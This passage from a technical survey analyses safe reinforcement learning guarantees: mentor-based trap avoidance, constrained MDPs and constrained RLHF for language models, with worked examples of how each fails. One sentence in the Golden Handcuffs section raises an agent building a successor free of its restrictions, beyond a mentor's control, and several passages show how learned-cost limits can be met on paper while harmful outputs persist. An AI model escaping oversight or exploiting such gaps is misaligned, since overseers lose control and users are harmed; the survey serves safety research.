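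In a simulation using two square kilometres of real terrain, a Mars rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. Without a safety constraint, it soon got stuck in a crater. With $\delta=0.98$ it gathered 2.4 times as much information about the terrain as it did without the constraint, and with $\delta=0.70$ about 11 times as much. A constraint based only on average probabilities did as badly as having no constraint.

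The 98% guarantee is weaker than it looks because it applies to each plan separately. The published algorithm replans after every step and takes the rover's current position as the new home, so the risks can add up over a mission.

The definition also forbids one-way moves that do no harm. A rover may not descend into a plain it cannot climb out of, even if everything the scientists want to study is there. If the state includes the remaining fuel, the rover can never return to its exact starting state, so the designers have to decide which changes count. The definition also allows some harmful actions. A van that injures a pedestrian still satisfies it if the van can drive back to the depot.

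### An advisor who avoids traps

The ability to return does not help an agent that cannot tell which of two untried actions is fatal. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning solves this problem with an advisor who can take over single actions. In the example where the good and fatal actions trade places between two environments, the agent delegates its first move. The advisor picks the good action, and the agent learns from this choice which environment it is in. It therefore avoids the loss of half the reward that would be unavoidable without an advisor.

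In general, the agent has $N$ hypotheses, each of which specifies the transition probabilities and the advisor's behaviour. The advisor must be $\varepsilon$-sane, meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, and that in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above $\varepsilon$. The agent repeats these steps.

1. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current beliefs, and plan as if it were true.
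2. Before each planned action, check that the advisor might take it in this state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it. If the advisor would never take it under one of them, delegate.
3. Update the beliefs using the new state and the advisor's action, and discard any hypothesis whose probability has become very small.

The advisor does not need to perform well. In a bandit without traps, an advisor who picks arms at random counts as sane, and the agent still learns which arm is best. An earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed an advisor who knows both the environment and the reward.

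With a discount factor $\gamma$ close enough to 1, and regret scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Kosoy proves that the regret is at most

$$C\left(N^6\ln N\Big(\frac1\varepsilon+A\Big)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $C$ is a constant and $\bar t$ measures the cost of errors that are not fatal. If the horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, total regret grows as its power 3/4 and the number of delegations as its power 1/4. Falling into a trap at the start with probability $q$ costs roughly a share $q$ of all reward, so the bound limits that probability too. But it takes a very long horizon to do so. With 100 hypotheses, four actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\bar t=0$ and $C=1$, the bound is below 1 only for horizons of more than 60 trillion steps.

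The quantity $\bar t$ matters because only permanent damage counts as a trap in this theory. If recovery from a mistake takes 10,000 steps, the mistake does not lower the reward attainable in the long run, and a sane advisor may make it. Such near-traps affect the bound only through $\bar t$. Raising $\bar t$ from 0 to 10,000 makes the bound ten times larger, and within each hypothesis the worst state determines its value, even if no sensible policy would go near that state. One remedy would be to treat long-lasting damage like permanent damage. The agent would first explore only with actions whose effects are easy to reverse under every hypothesis, and add others as the evidence shows that they are safe. Kosoy's theorem does not cover such an agent.

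### Asking only when a situation is unfamiliar

Kosoy's agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, so it could eventually ask about each one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, since a real agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. Their agent never observes rewards and learns only from a mentor, who shows which action they would take in the current state. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, with each following its own path from the same start. An agent that falls into a trap at the first step therefore adds to its regret at every later step.

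The theorem needs three assumptions.

- Knowledge transfers between similar states. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and each state is a list of $n$ numbers, then for some constant $\kappa$ and all states $s$ and $s'$,
$$\big\|P(\cdot\mid s,\pi^m(s))-P(\cdot\mid s,\pi^m(s'))\big\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\kappa\,\|s-s'\| .$$
The left side is the largest difference that copying the mentor's action from $s'$ can make to the probability of any event at the next step.
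- The mentor has a fixed policy with one action per state, and answers before the agent has to act. The policy need not be optimal.
- The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class is simple enough to learn.

For two actions, a standard measure of simplicity is the VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of states on which policies in the class can produce every combination of actions. The rule "drive if the water is shallower than some depth" has a VC dimension of 1, but an adversary could force endless mistakes by always choosing a depth between the deepest known "drive" and the shallowest known "turn back". The theorem therefore requires enough randomness that no set of states is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution. Without this randomness, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how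 many mistakes even an adversary can force.

Some assumptions of this kind are necessary. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that if similarity is the only assumption about the mentor's policy, an algorithm whose questions become rare can be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Without the similarity assumption, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even if the class has finite VC dimension and the states are random in the sense above.

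The algorithm combines a default rule, which predicts the mentor's action, with a test of familiarity. When the default rule proposes an action, the agent considers the past states in which it asked because of unfamiliarity and the mentor took that same action, and finds the one nearest to the current state. If that state is farther away than a radius $\rho$, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and stores the answer. Otherwise, it follows the default rule. The agent also asks at random in a small share of steps, and the default rule learns only from these random questions.

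### A first encounter with ice

Suppose a van meets flooded roads, each described by the water's depth in centimetres and the air temperature in degrees. The radius is 2. So far the mentor has driven through at (10, 8) and turned back at (30, 9).

At (11, 9) the default rule proposes driving. The nearest driving record is 1.4 away, so the van drives without asking. If the rule had proposed turning back, the van would have asked, because the nearest record of turning back is 19 away.

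In winter the van comes to a road at (10, −12). The depth is familiar, and the default rule proposes driving. But the nearest driving record is 20 away, so the van asks the mentor, who expects ice and turns back. The next morning the van comes to a road at (10, −11). If the default rule still proposes driving, the van asks again. Once a random question has corrected the rule, the rule proposes turning back. The previous day's record of turning back is only 1 away, so the van turns back without help.

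If the default rule is wrong and the van does not ask, the proposed action adds at most $2\kappa$ to the probability of a catastrophe. This follows from the similarity assumption, because the mentor has taken the same action at most 2 units away.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Over $T$ steps, the algorithm sets the radius to $\rho=T^{-1/(n+1)}$. The default rule makes on the order of $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ mistakes and each adds at most $\kappa\rho$ to the risk, so the total added risk, compared with the mentor, is of order

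$$\kappa\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}\left(d\log T+\frac1\sigma\right).$$

This sum of risks goes to zero as $T$ grows because the agent knows $T$ in advance and uses a smaller radius for a longer run.

Plaut and colleagues then prove that an algorithm which avoids catastrophe in this sense also earns reward. If the total added risk is at most $R(T)$ for every environment and every way of assigning catastrophe probabilities that satisfies the assumptions, the regret in an MDP is at most $(T+1)\,R(T)$, provided the rewards satisfy the similarity assumption too. (A second version of the theorem drops this proviso.)

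The words "every way" are essential, because a parked van that delivers nothing would satisfy a guarantee against crashes alone. The agent never sees which events count as catastrophes, so it behaves the same way if missing the turn to the customer counts as one. If it does count, the total probability that a wrong action diverts the agent from the mentor's path is at most about $R(T)$, and a diversion reduces total reward by at most $T$.

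The algorithm above has regret of order $\kappa\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}(d\log T+1/\sigma)$ and asks an expected number of questions of order $T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}(d+1/\sigma+\mathbb{E}[D^n])$, where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits. Both are sublinear, even when errors are permanent, but the questions become rare very slowly. The table sets all constants and the factors in brackets to 1.

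| Numbers describing a state | Share of steps with a question, in a million steps | Run length at which the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

The agent needs enough answers from its mentor to cover the space of possible situations. If each feature ranges over 60 units and the radius is 2, it needs roughly 30 answers for one feature, 900 for two and 600 trillion for ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest starting from a set of recorded mentor decisions, which would remove the need for many of these answers.

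### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over a mixture of all computable environments, weighted towards those with shorter programs. The approach requires no measure of distance between states. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs also allow a reward of $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore believes that it could lose much more than it could gain by trying something new.

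A mentor takes over for one step whenever the predicted value, a discounted average of future rewards, is $-1$ or less. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to receiving a reward of $-L$ forever, the predicted value is at most $1-(L+1)q$, so the mentor takes over once $q$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, which is 0.2% for $L=999$. At step $t$, a mentor also takes over at random with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and stays in control for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not try itself. With $\gamma=0.99$, these random takeovers fill about 70% of the time around step one million and 4% around step one trillion.

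The capability theorem compares the agent with its mentors. Let $V_t^\tau$ be the true value of following mentor $\tau$ from step $t$ onwards, $V_t^{\mathrm{GH}}$ the agent's own value, and $\mathcal T_\epsilon$ the mentors that the random draw selects with probability at least $\epsilon$. Write $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ for the agent's effective horizon and $b=\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the weight of the true environment in the mixture. If the true environment never gives a negative reward, then for every $\epsilon>0$

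$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\Big\{0,\max_{\tau\in\mathcal T_\epsilon}V_t^\tau-V_t^{\mathrm{GH}}\Big\}^2\le{}&T^{2/3}\Big[6(L+1)^2+4b\,(L+2)^2/\epsilon^2+\tfrac14h\ln T\Big]\\
&+(L+1)^2\Big[12h^2\,T^{1/3}+8bLh^3\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The theorem's second part bounds the expected number of steps up to $T$ at which some mentor with a selection probability of at least $\epsilon/\log T$ would do better by $\epsilon$ or more. This number grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$.

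Both parts start the comparison from the agent's current position, as asymptotic optimality does, so protection against traps must come from the safety theorem.

### What the safety theorem says about simple events

The safety theorem concerns predicates, yes-or-no questions about the history of actions, observations and rewards. A predicate $E$ must be decidable, meaning that some program always answers it correctly, and $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest such program. There is a constant $C$, the same for all predicates, histories and values of $L$, such that if the agent's own reward-maximising policy takes an action that makes $E$ true for the $n$-th time, then

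$$n\log_2^2(n+1)>L\cdot2^{-K(E)-C}.$$

In particular, if $L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$, the agent never makes $E$ true until a mentor has done so.

The proof relies on the agent considering a wide range of environments possible. Before $E$ has happened, no evidence can rule out an environment in which $E$ brings a reward of $-L$ forever. If $E$ has a short program, so does that environment, and its weight is therefore at least about $2^{-K(E)}$. If $L$ is large enough, even this small probability determines the agent's choice.

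Each extra bit in the description doubles the necessary $L$. A predicate of 100 bits needs an $L$ of at least $10^{30}$ even if $C$ is zero, and the capability bound grows at least as fast as $L^2$. Even for $L=999$, the bound's term $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$ alone exceeds the largest possible shortfall until $T$ is above $10^{20}$. "The valve opened while the alarm was on" may have a short program, but "somebody died because of this action" almost certainly does not. The history must also contain enough information to determine whether the predicate holds, so harm that the agent's sensors never detect is hard to cover.

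The theorem does not distinguish between good and bad events. A treatment that no mentor has used counts as novel, just as a poisoning does, and Ebtekar and Cohen accept that the agent may never achieve results its mentors cannot. They also note that the agent is not computable, and that it might build a successor without its restrictions, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

### Mentors who err, answer late or do not know

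A mentor's error affects each method differently. Plaut and colleagues measure their agent against its mentor, so it can copy all the mentor's bad habits and still have zero regret. A random slip is worse, because their mentor always acts the same way in the same state. If the mentor once drives the van through 40 centimetres of water by mistake and the van survives, that action stays on record, and the van will then drive through similar floods without asking whenever the default rule proposes it. In Kosoy's algorithm, an advisor's slip may lead directly into the trap. Even if it does not, the algorithm assigns zero probability to the true hypothesis if that hypothesis rules out the advisor's action.

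Golden Handcuffs tolerates some errors if $L$ is large. When $L$ is 1,024 times the minimum for a predicate, the agent itself cannot cause the event until it has happened 37 times. With several mentors, the agent is as competent as the best of them but only as safe as the most reckless, because any one of them can make the guarantee for an event lapse.

In all three models, the mentor acts within the same step, before the environment changes. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a communication delay of 16.6 minutes for the Mars rover, which could drive about 20 metres in that time. An agent that has to wait for the mentor needs a safe way to act in the meantime, such as a known safe policy, and none of the three theorems provides one.

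It is also doubtful that the mentor will know the answer. The agent asks when a situation is new to it, and many of those situations will be new to the mentor too. Yet Kosoy requires the advisor to be sane in every state, and Plaut and colleagues give the mentor no way to answer "I don't know". Ebtekar and Cohen raise the related worry that a mentor takes over in situations created by other policies, which the mentor might never have got into.

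*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain, which helps only where doing nothing is harmless. An algorithm that acts in the first round regardless of the input can have infinite expected regret. If every input is far from anything familiar, the algorithm cannot explore safely, and sublinear regret is impossible. When inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret, although the bound grows exponentially with the number of features.

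### A dangerous state that looks familiar

The van asked about the icy road because temperature was one of its two features. Without a thermometer, it would register the road at (10, −12) only as a road with 10 centimetres of water, at distance zero from one where the mentor drove, so it would not ask. The theorem is still true, but its similarity assumption fails here, and nothing in the van's data reveals the failure.

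The assumption also rules out abrupt changes in safety between similar states. If the mentor drives through water 19.9 centimetres deep but turns back at 20.1, the two actions must be almost equally safe at both depths. That is plausible for water but false at the edge of a cliff. Plaut and colleagues consider a spot on an X-ray whose cancer risk jumps at 3 millimetres, and argue that a good encoding would place 3 and 3.1 millimetres far apart. The agent needs only a reliable measure of how far the present state is from past ones, not the encoding itself. But they acknowledge that such a measure amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

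Given a thermometer, Golden Handcuffs would detect the first frost without any such measure, because a very short program can check whether the temperature is below zero.

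## How the guarantees relate and what happens when their assumptions fail

A robot carries parcels across a mountainside. On the ledge path it earns 1 per trip, except on the 1% of trips when it falls and earns nothing. After a fall, someone returns it to the start. On the long path it earns 0.8 per trip and never falls. The robot knows all these numbers and has nothing left to learn, so any difference in its behaviour comes from which guarantee it must satisfy.

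### One ledge under five rules

The ledge earns an average of 0.99 per trip, so a robot that only maximises reward always takes it. A conservative constraint with the long path as baseline and $\alpha=0.1$ allows the ledge, because it requires an average of only 0.72. A limit of 0.005 expected falls per trip allows the robot to take the ledge on at most half of its trips. A δ-shield with $\delta=0.99$ only just allows the ledge, because its 99% chance of staying safe is exactly 0.99 times the safest option's 100%. An absolute shield forbids the ledge because a fall is possible.

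The table gives totals over 1,000 trips for a robot that earns as much per trip as each rule permits. In the last two columns, the robot follows the same policy, but nobody recovers it after a fall, so it earns nothing from then on.

| Rule | Trips on the ledge | Expected reward | Expected falls | Expected reward without recovery | Chance of a fall without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise reward | All | 990 | 10 | 99 | Above 99.9% |
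| Conservative constraint | All | 990 | 10 | 99 | Above 99.9% |
| Cost limit | Half | 895 | 5 | 178 | 99.3% |
| δ-shield | All | 990 | 10 | 99 | Above 99.9% |
| Absolute shield | None | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 |

If the robot can recover from a fall, the policy with zero regret falls ten times, and the policy that never falls has a regret of 190. If it can't recover, the safest of the three policies in the table also earns the most reward.

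A planner that treats all 1,000 trips as one long episode would find a policy that earns even more. Taking the ledge earns 0.19 more per trip but carries a 1% chance of losing all later earnings, so maximising reward keeps the robot off the ledge only while it has more than 19 left to earn. The best policy therefore uses the long path for 978 trips and the ledge for the last 22. It earns 802 on average, two more than the absolute shield allows, and has a 20% chance of ending in a fall.

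The other rules have different effects when the robot cannot recover from a fall. If the conservative constraint counts expected reward over the whole run, a robot that takes the ledge on every trip does not violate it until trip 69, when the chance that it has already fallen is about one half. Returning to the long path then does not help a robot that has fallen. The δ-shield's decisions do not change, because the long path is still perfectly safe and each ledge trip still has a 99% chance of success. The cost limit protects the robot only if the designers apply it to the whole run. A limit of 0.005 expected falls would then let the robot toss a coin on one trip to decide whether to take the ledge, and it would have to take the long path on every other trip.

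### Which guarantees reduce to others

Efroni and colleagues treat conservative exploration as a CMDP with lost reward as the cost, but they require the policy to beat the baseline only "in the long run". This omits the conservative constraint's requirement after each episode. Let $b$ be the baseline's expected reward per episode, so that a policy's cost is $b-V_r^\pi$ and the threshold is $\alpha b$. The conservative constraint then requires that the weak violation not be positive after any episode. This is looser than a limit on every episode, because good episodes offset bad ones. After 100 trips on the long path, the conservative constraint allows 11 trips in a row with no reward, while the episode-wise limit allows none.

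It is also stricter than the guarantees of most CMDP algorithms. OptCMDP, for example, may exceed its threshold by a total of order $\sqrt K$. The two problems have the same form, but an algorithm for one does not necessarily provide the guarantee of the other.

Wendl and colleagues choose CMDPs partly for their "capacity to generalize several notable formulations of safety". A CMDP can formally express the requirement that an absolute shield enforces. If a fall costs 1 and the threshold is 0, a policy meets the limit exactly when it never falls. But costs cannot be negative here, so no policy can have a cost below the threshold, and the margin $\xi$ is zero. The theorems that divide by $\xi$ then guarantee nothing. The shield's designers also state in advance that a fall from the ledge is possible, whereas a CMDP learner must find this out from data.

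Kitamura and colleagues likewise describe step-wise limits as a special case of episode-wise safety. The reduction is exact if the cost of each step is its excess over the step limit and the episode's threshold is 0, which again leaves no margin. Treating step-wise limits this way can also give a looser regret bound. In their comparison for linear CMDPs, a method designed for step-wise limits has a regret bound smaller than theirs by a factor of $dH^2$, which is 500 for five features and ten steps.

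Some guarantees do not fit unless the problem is changed. A limit on tail risk depends on the whole distribution of an episode's cost, so the state must at least include the cost so far. A δ-shield has no equivalent threshold, because the total risk it permits grows with the number of decisions. Learning from a mentor resembles a conservative constraint with the mentor as baseline. However, Plaut and colleagues' agent cannot itself run the mentor's policy and never observes a reward, so it could not compute a budget.

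### What each guarantee assumes

| Guarantee | Prior safe policy | Model | Resets | What the agent observes | Cost or specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, CUCRL2 | A baseline | Learned; every policy must reach every state | None | State and reward | None; harm must lower the reward |
| Small total violation, OptCMDP | Not supplied, but a safe policy must exist | Learned; finite states | Every episode | State | Observed during learning |
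| No violation in any episode, OptPess-LP | A strictly safe policy and its cost | Learned; finite states | Every episode | State | Observed during learning |
| No violation in any episode, SOOPER | A policy safe under every plausible model | Smooth dynamics, reliable error bars | Every episode | State | Given |
| Lyapunov function for a cost limit | A policy within the limit | Known transition probabilities | Every episode | State | Given |
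| Lyapunov function for stability | A controller that is stable near the goal | Rough model, reliable error bars | Manual | State, possibly with noise | A goal and a Lyapunov function |
| Absolute shield | None, but a winning start | Every possible transition | None | Whatever the rules depend on | Given rules |
| Robust probabilistic shield | None | Samples of every action | For sampling | State | Given unsafe states |
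| Asking a mentor | A mentor on call | Similar states need similar actions | None | State | None; the mentor supplies it |

A method that drops one assumption usually needs another in its place. Wendl and colleagues point out that the stability method of Berkenkamp and colleagues requires someone to reset the system by hand at every time step. Another algorithm, MASE, avoids unsafe states with high probability but needs an emergency stop that works in any state. A robot halfway along a ledge in a strong wind may not have one.

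Only three of the methods in the table work without resets. One of them, CUCRL2, assumes that there are no cliffs the agent can't get back up. If a robot could fall off such a cliff and nobody would recover it, the remaining options are rules written in advance or a mentor who knows about the cliff.

### Failures that no formulation prevents

Suppose the long path crosses a field, the robot damages crops whenever it takes that path, and the designers forgot to include this damage in either the reward or the cost. A robot that only maximises reward never enters the field. Under the cost limit it crosses the field on about 500 of 1,000 trips, and under the absolute shield it crosses on all 1,000. In this example, a stricter guarantee against falls leads to more crop damage.

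Wendl and colleagues argue that a separate cost signal prevents agents from earning reward through harmful behaviour. This works only for behaviour that is assigned a cost, and a fall adds to the cost only if the sensor records it. If the sensor misses half of the falls, the ledge appears to have a fall rate of 0.005, so the robot can use it on every trip and still appear to meet the limit. In 1,000 trips, the robot falls ten times, but only five falls are recorded.

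A wrong model is harder to notice. Suppose the ledge is safe when dry, but half of all trips end in a fall on the 2% of days when it is icy. The average fall rate is still 1%. A learner that assumes the same rate every day makes 1,000 summer trips without falling. Its 95% upper limit for the fall rate is then 0.3%, so it uses the ledge without restriction, including on the first icy day. Another 1,000 summer trips would halve the upper limit without making the ledge any safer on icy days.

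The same happens with more elaborate intervals. In the linear model of Kitamura and colleagues, the interval's width depends on how much data the learner has in each direction of the feature space, and on the designers' limits for the weights and the noise. It shrinks with more data whether or not the true costs are linear. In SOOPER's theory, a model of the robot remains plausible only if it lies inside the confidence sets of all episodes so far. This is a further weakness, because if one of these sets wrongly excludes the true dynamics, later data cannot bring them back. Engineers can recalibrate a model's error bars, but only against situations they have data for.

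Even with a correct model, the intervals fail with probability up to $\delta$, and the theorem then places no limit on cost. If an episode can cost at most $H$, the overall expected cost per episode is at most

$$\tau+\delta H .$$

With $H=1$, $\tau=0.005$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is 0.015, three times the limit that the designers chose. The limit means roughly what it appears to mean only if $\delta H$ is well below $\tau$. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.0001 makes intervals of the usual kind only about 41% wider. But hardly anyone could be 99.99% sure that the model itself is right, so the smaller $\delta$ mostly makes the theorem sound more certain than the designers can be.

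### Constrained fine-tuning of language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates helpfulness from harmfulness. It trains a reward model $r$ and a cost model $c$, and then solves

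$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le\tau,$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's response, and the KL term keeps the model close to a reference model. This is a CMDP with one step per episode. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

Language models easily meet most of the conditions in the table. Each prompt starts a new one-step episode, so resetting is trivial and there are no transitions to learn. A model that refuses harmful questions can serve as the safe policy, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) suggests. The condition in the last column is harder to meet because nobody can supply the true cost of a response, so the constraint usually applies to a neural network's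 estimate of it.

Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets even this limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a test after training. Its method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains a candidate model on the rest under a stricter limit. It then uses the reserved prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average cost. If the bound is within the threshold, the method returns the candidate; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

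With probability at least $1-\delta$, HC-RLHF does not return a model whose expected learned cost is above the threshold. The proof assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. The second assumption is fragile because attackers can change the mix. If 1% of prompts lead to a cost of 20 and the rest to $-1$, the average cost is $-0.79$, but it rises to 1.1 if attackers raise the share of costly prompts to 10%. In 30 trials with $\delta=0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model, which is just enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%.

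The meaning of the threshold is less clear. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, which determine only differences in cost. If 5 were subtracted from every cost, the model would predict the annotators' choices equally well, but a test at zero would be much easier to pass. Safe RLHF also uses labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, which make zero the boundary between the two.

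### Averages and tails of learned costs

A model can also pass such a test even if many of its responses are harmful. For example, with 4,000 test prompts and normally distributed costs with a mean of $-0.15$ and a standard deviation of 5, the upper limit for $\delta=0.1$ is about $-0.05$. The model passes, although 49% of its responses have a positive cost.

This is the same error cancellation as in weak violation, except that it happens between responses. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call it "safety compensation" and observed it in practice. They started from a model whose average cost was within the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the expected-cost limit did not make it safer. Their method, RePO, penalises only the positive part of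 each cost, and it reduced the number of unsafe responses.

RePO is meant to keep the cost of every response at or below 0, and Peng and colleagues prove that their penalised problem is equivalent to this if the multiplier can grow without limit. Again, there is no margin. With a multiplier of 10, a response style that gains 1 in reward and has a 1% chance of a cost of 5 is still worth using, because the expected penalty is only 0.5. A language model also gives almost any text some probability, so it can't meet a strict limit on every possible response unless a filter blocks some of them.

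Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of learned costs with that of a reference model. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of the model's responses stay within. Their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1\big[Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big]_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa .$$

The aim is a model with lower costs at every level, including the tail, but the formula counts only decreases in cost. Suppose the reference model always has a cost of 0, and the new one has a cost of $-2$ in 99% of responses and 50 in the other 1%. The integral is 1.98, so the new model passes for $\kappa=1$ even though its tail is far worse. RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF in the experiments, but the constraint as stated does not guarantee a better tail.

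### What the proofs say about training

None of these methods limits the cost of every intermediate model during training. Fine-tuning also inherits the oscillation of primal-dual methods, which matters because developers deploy the last model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a simple problem with the same structure in which each update multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+a^2}$, where $a$ depends on the step size. For $a=0.1$, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 updates.

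Their remedy, which they call optimism, is to correct each update with a prediction of the next one. It doesn't involve confidence intervals. If the algorithm could choose any distribution over responses, the last policy would converge to the best one within the limit. For a neural network, the proof shows only that the last policy converges to a neighbourhood of that best policy. The size of the neighbourhood depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

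Du and colleagues prove a bound on the true expected cost instead of a learned one. They assume that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of judging one response more harmful than another equal the difference in their true costs. The guarantee covers a model drawn at random from all training rounds, and its error term contains the square root of the number of possible prompts and responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, far more than any dataset covers. In their experiments, they fixed the multiplier by hand or updated it with a learned cost model, so the experiments did not test the theorem.

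A second version of the algorithm collects new comparisons during training. It favours responses that the data do not yet cover, so annotators see some that may be harmful.

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) avoids training a cost model because it may have the wrong form or fail on unfamiliar responses. The paper proves convergence for conversations of any length, but assumes a known formula that links harmlessness to the annotators' answers. It also assumes that annotators call a conversation at the threshold "harmless" exactly half the time. If they do so 60% of the time and the formula is logistic, the algorithm accepts conversations about 0.4 below the required harmlessness.

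Recent experiments suggest that errors in the cost signal can make a cost constraint ineffective. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains image-and-text models with GRPO, a method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. With an off-the-shelf safety scorer, the scorer's bias determined the multiplier, whatever budget the designers had set. For example, if the budget allows 5% harmful responses and the scorer reports 4% when the true rate is 9%, the multiplier falls to zero. The paper corrected the scorer with a few hundred labelled responses and kept the multiplier from cancelling out when GRPO rescales the scores. Together, these changes reduced harmful responses to 4.8%, compared with 8.9% under standard GRPO. The same language model labelled the responses for both the correction and the evaluation, so any harm it overlooks is missing from both.

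A better cost signal is not always enough to make an agent safe. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for medical agents, an agent trained with a constrained version of GRPO used safety signals from the environment and still missed 82.1% of the referrals that patients needed. The researchers had capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, and this also capped the penalty for missing a referral.
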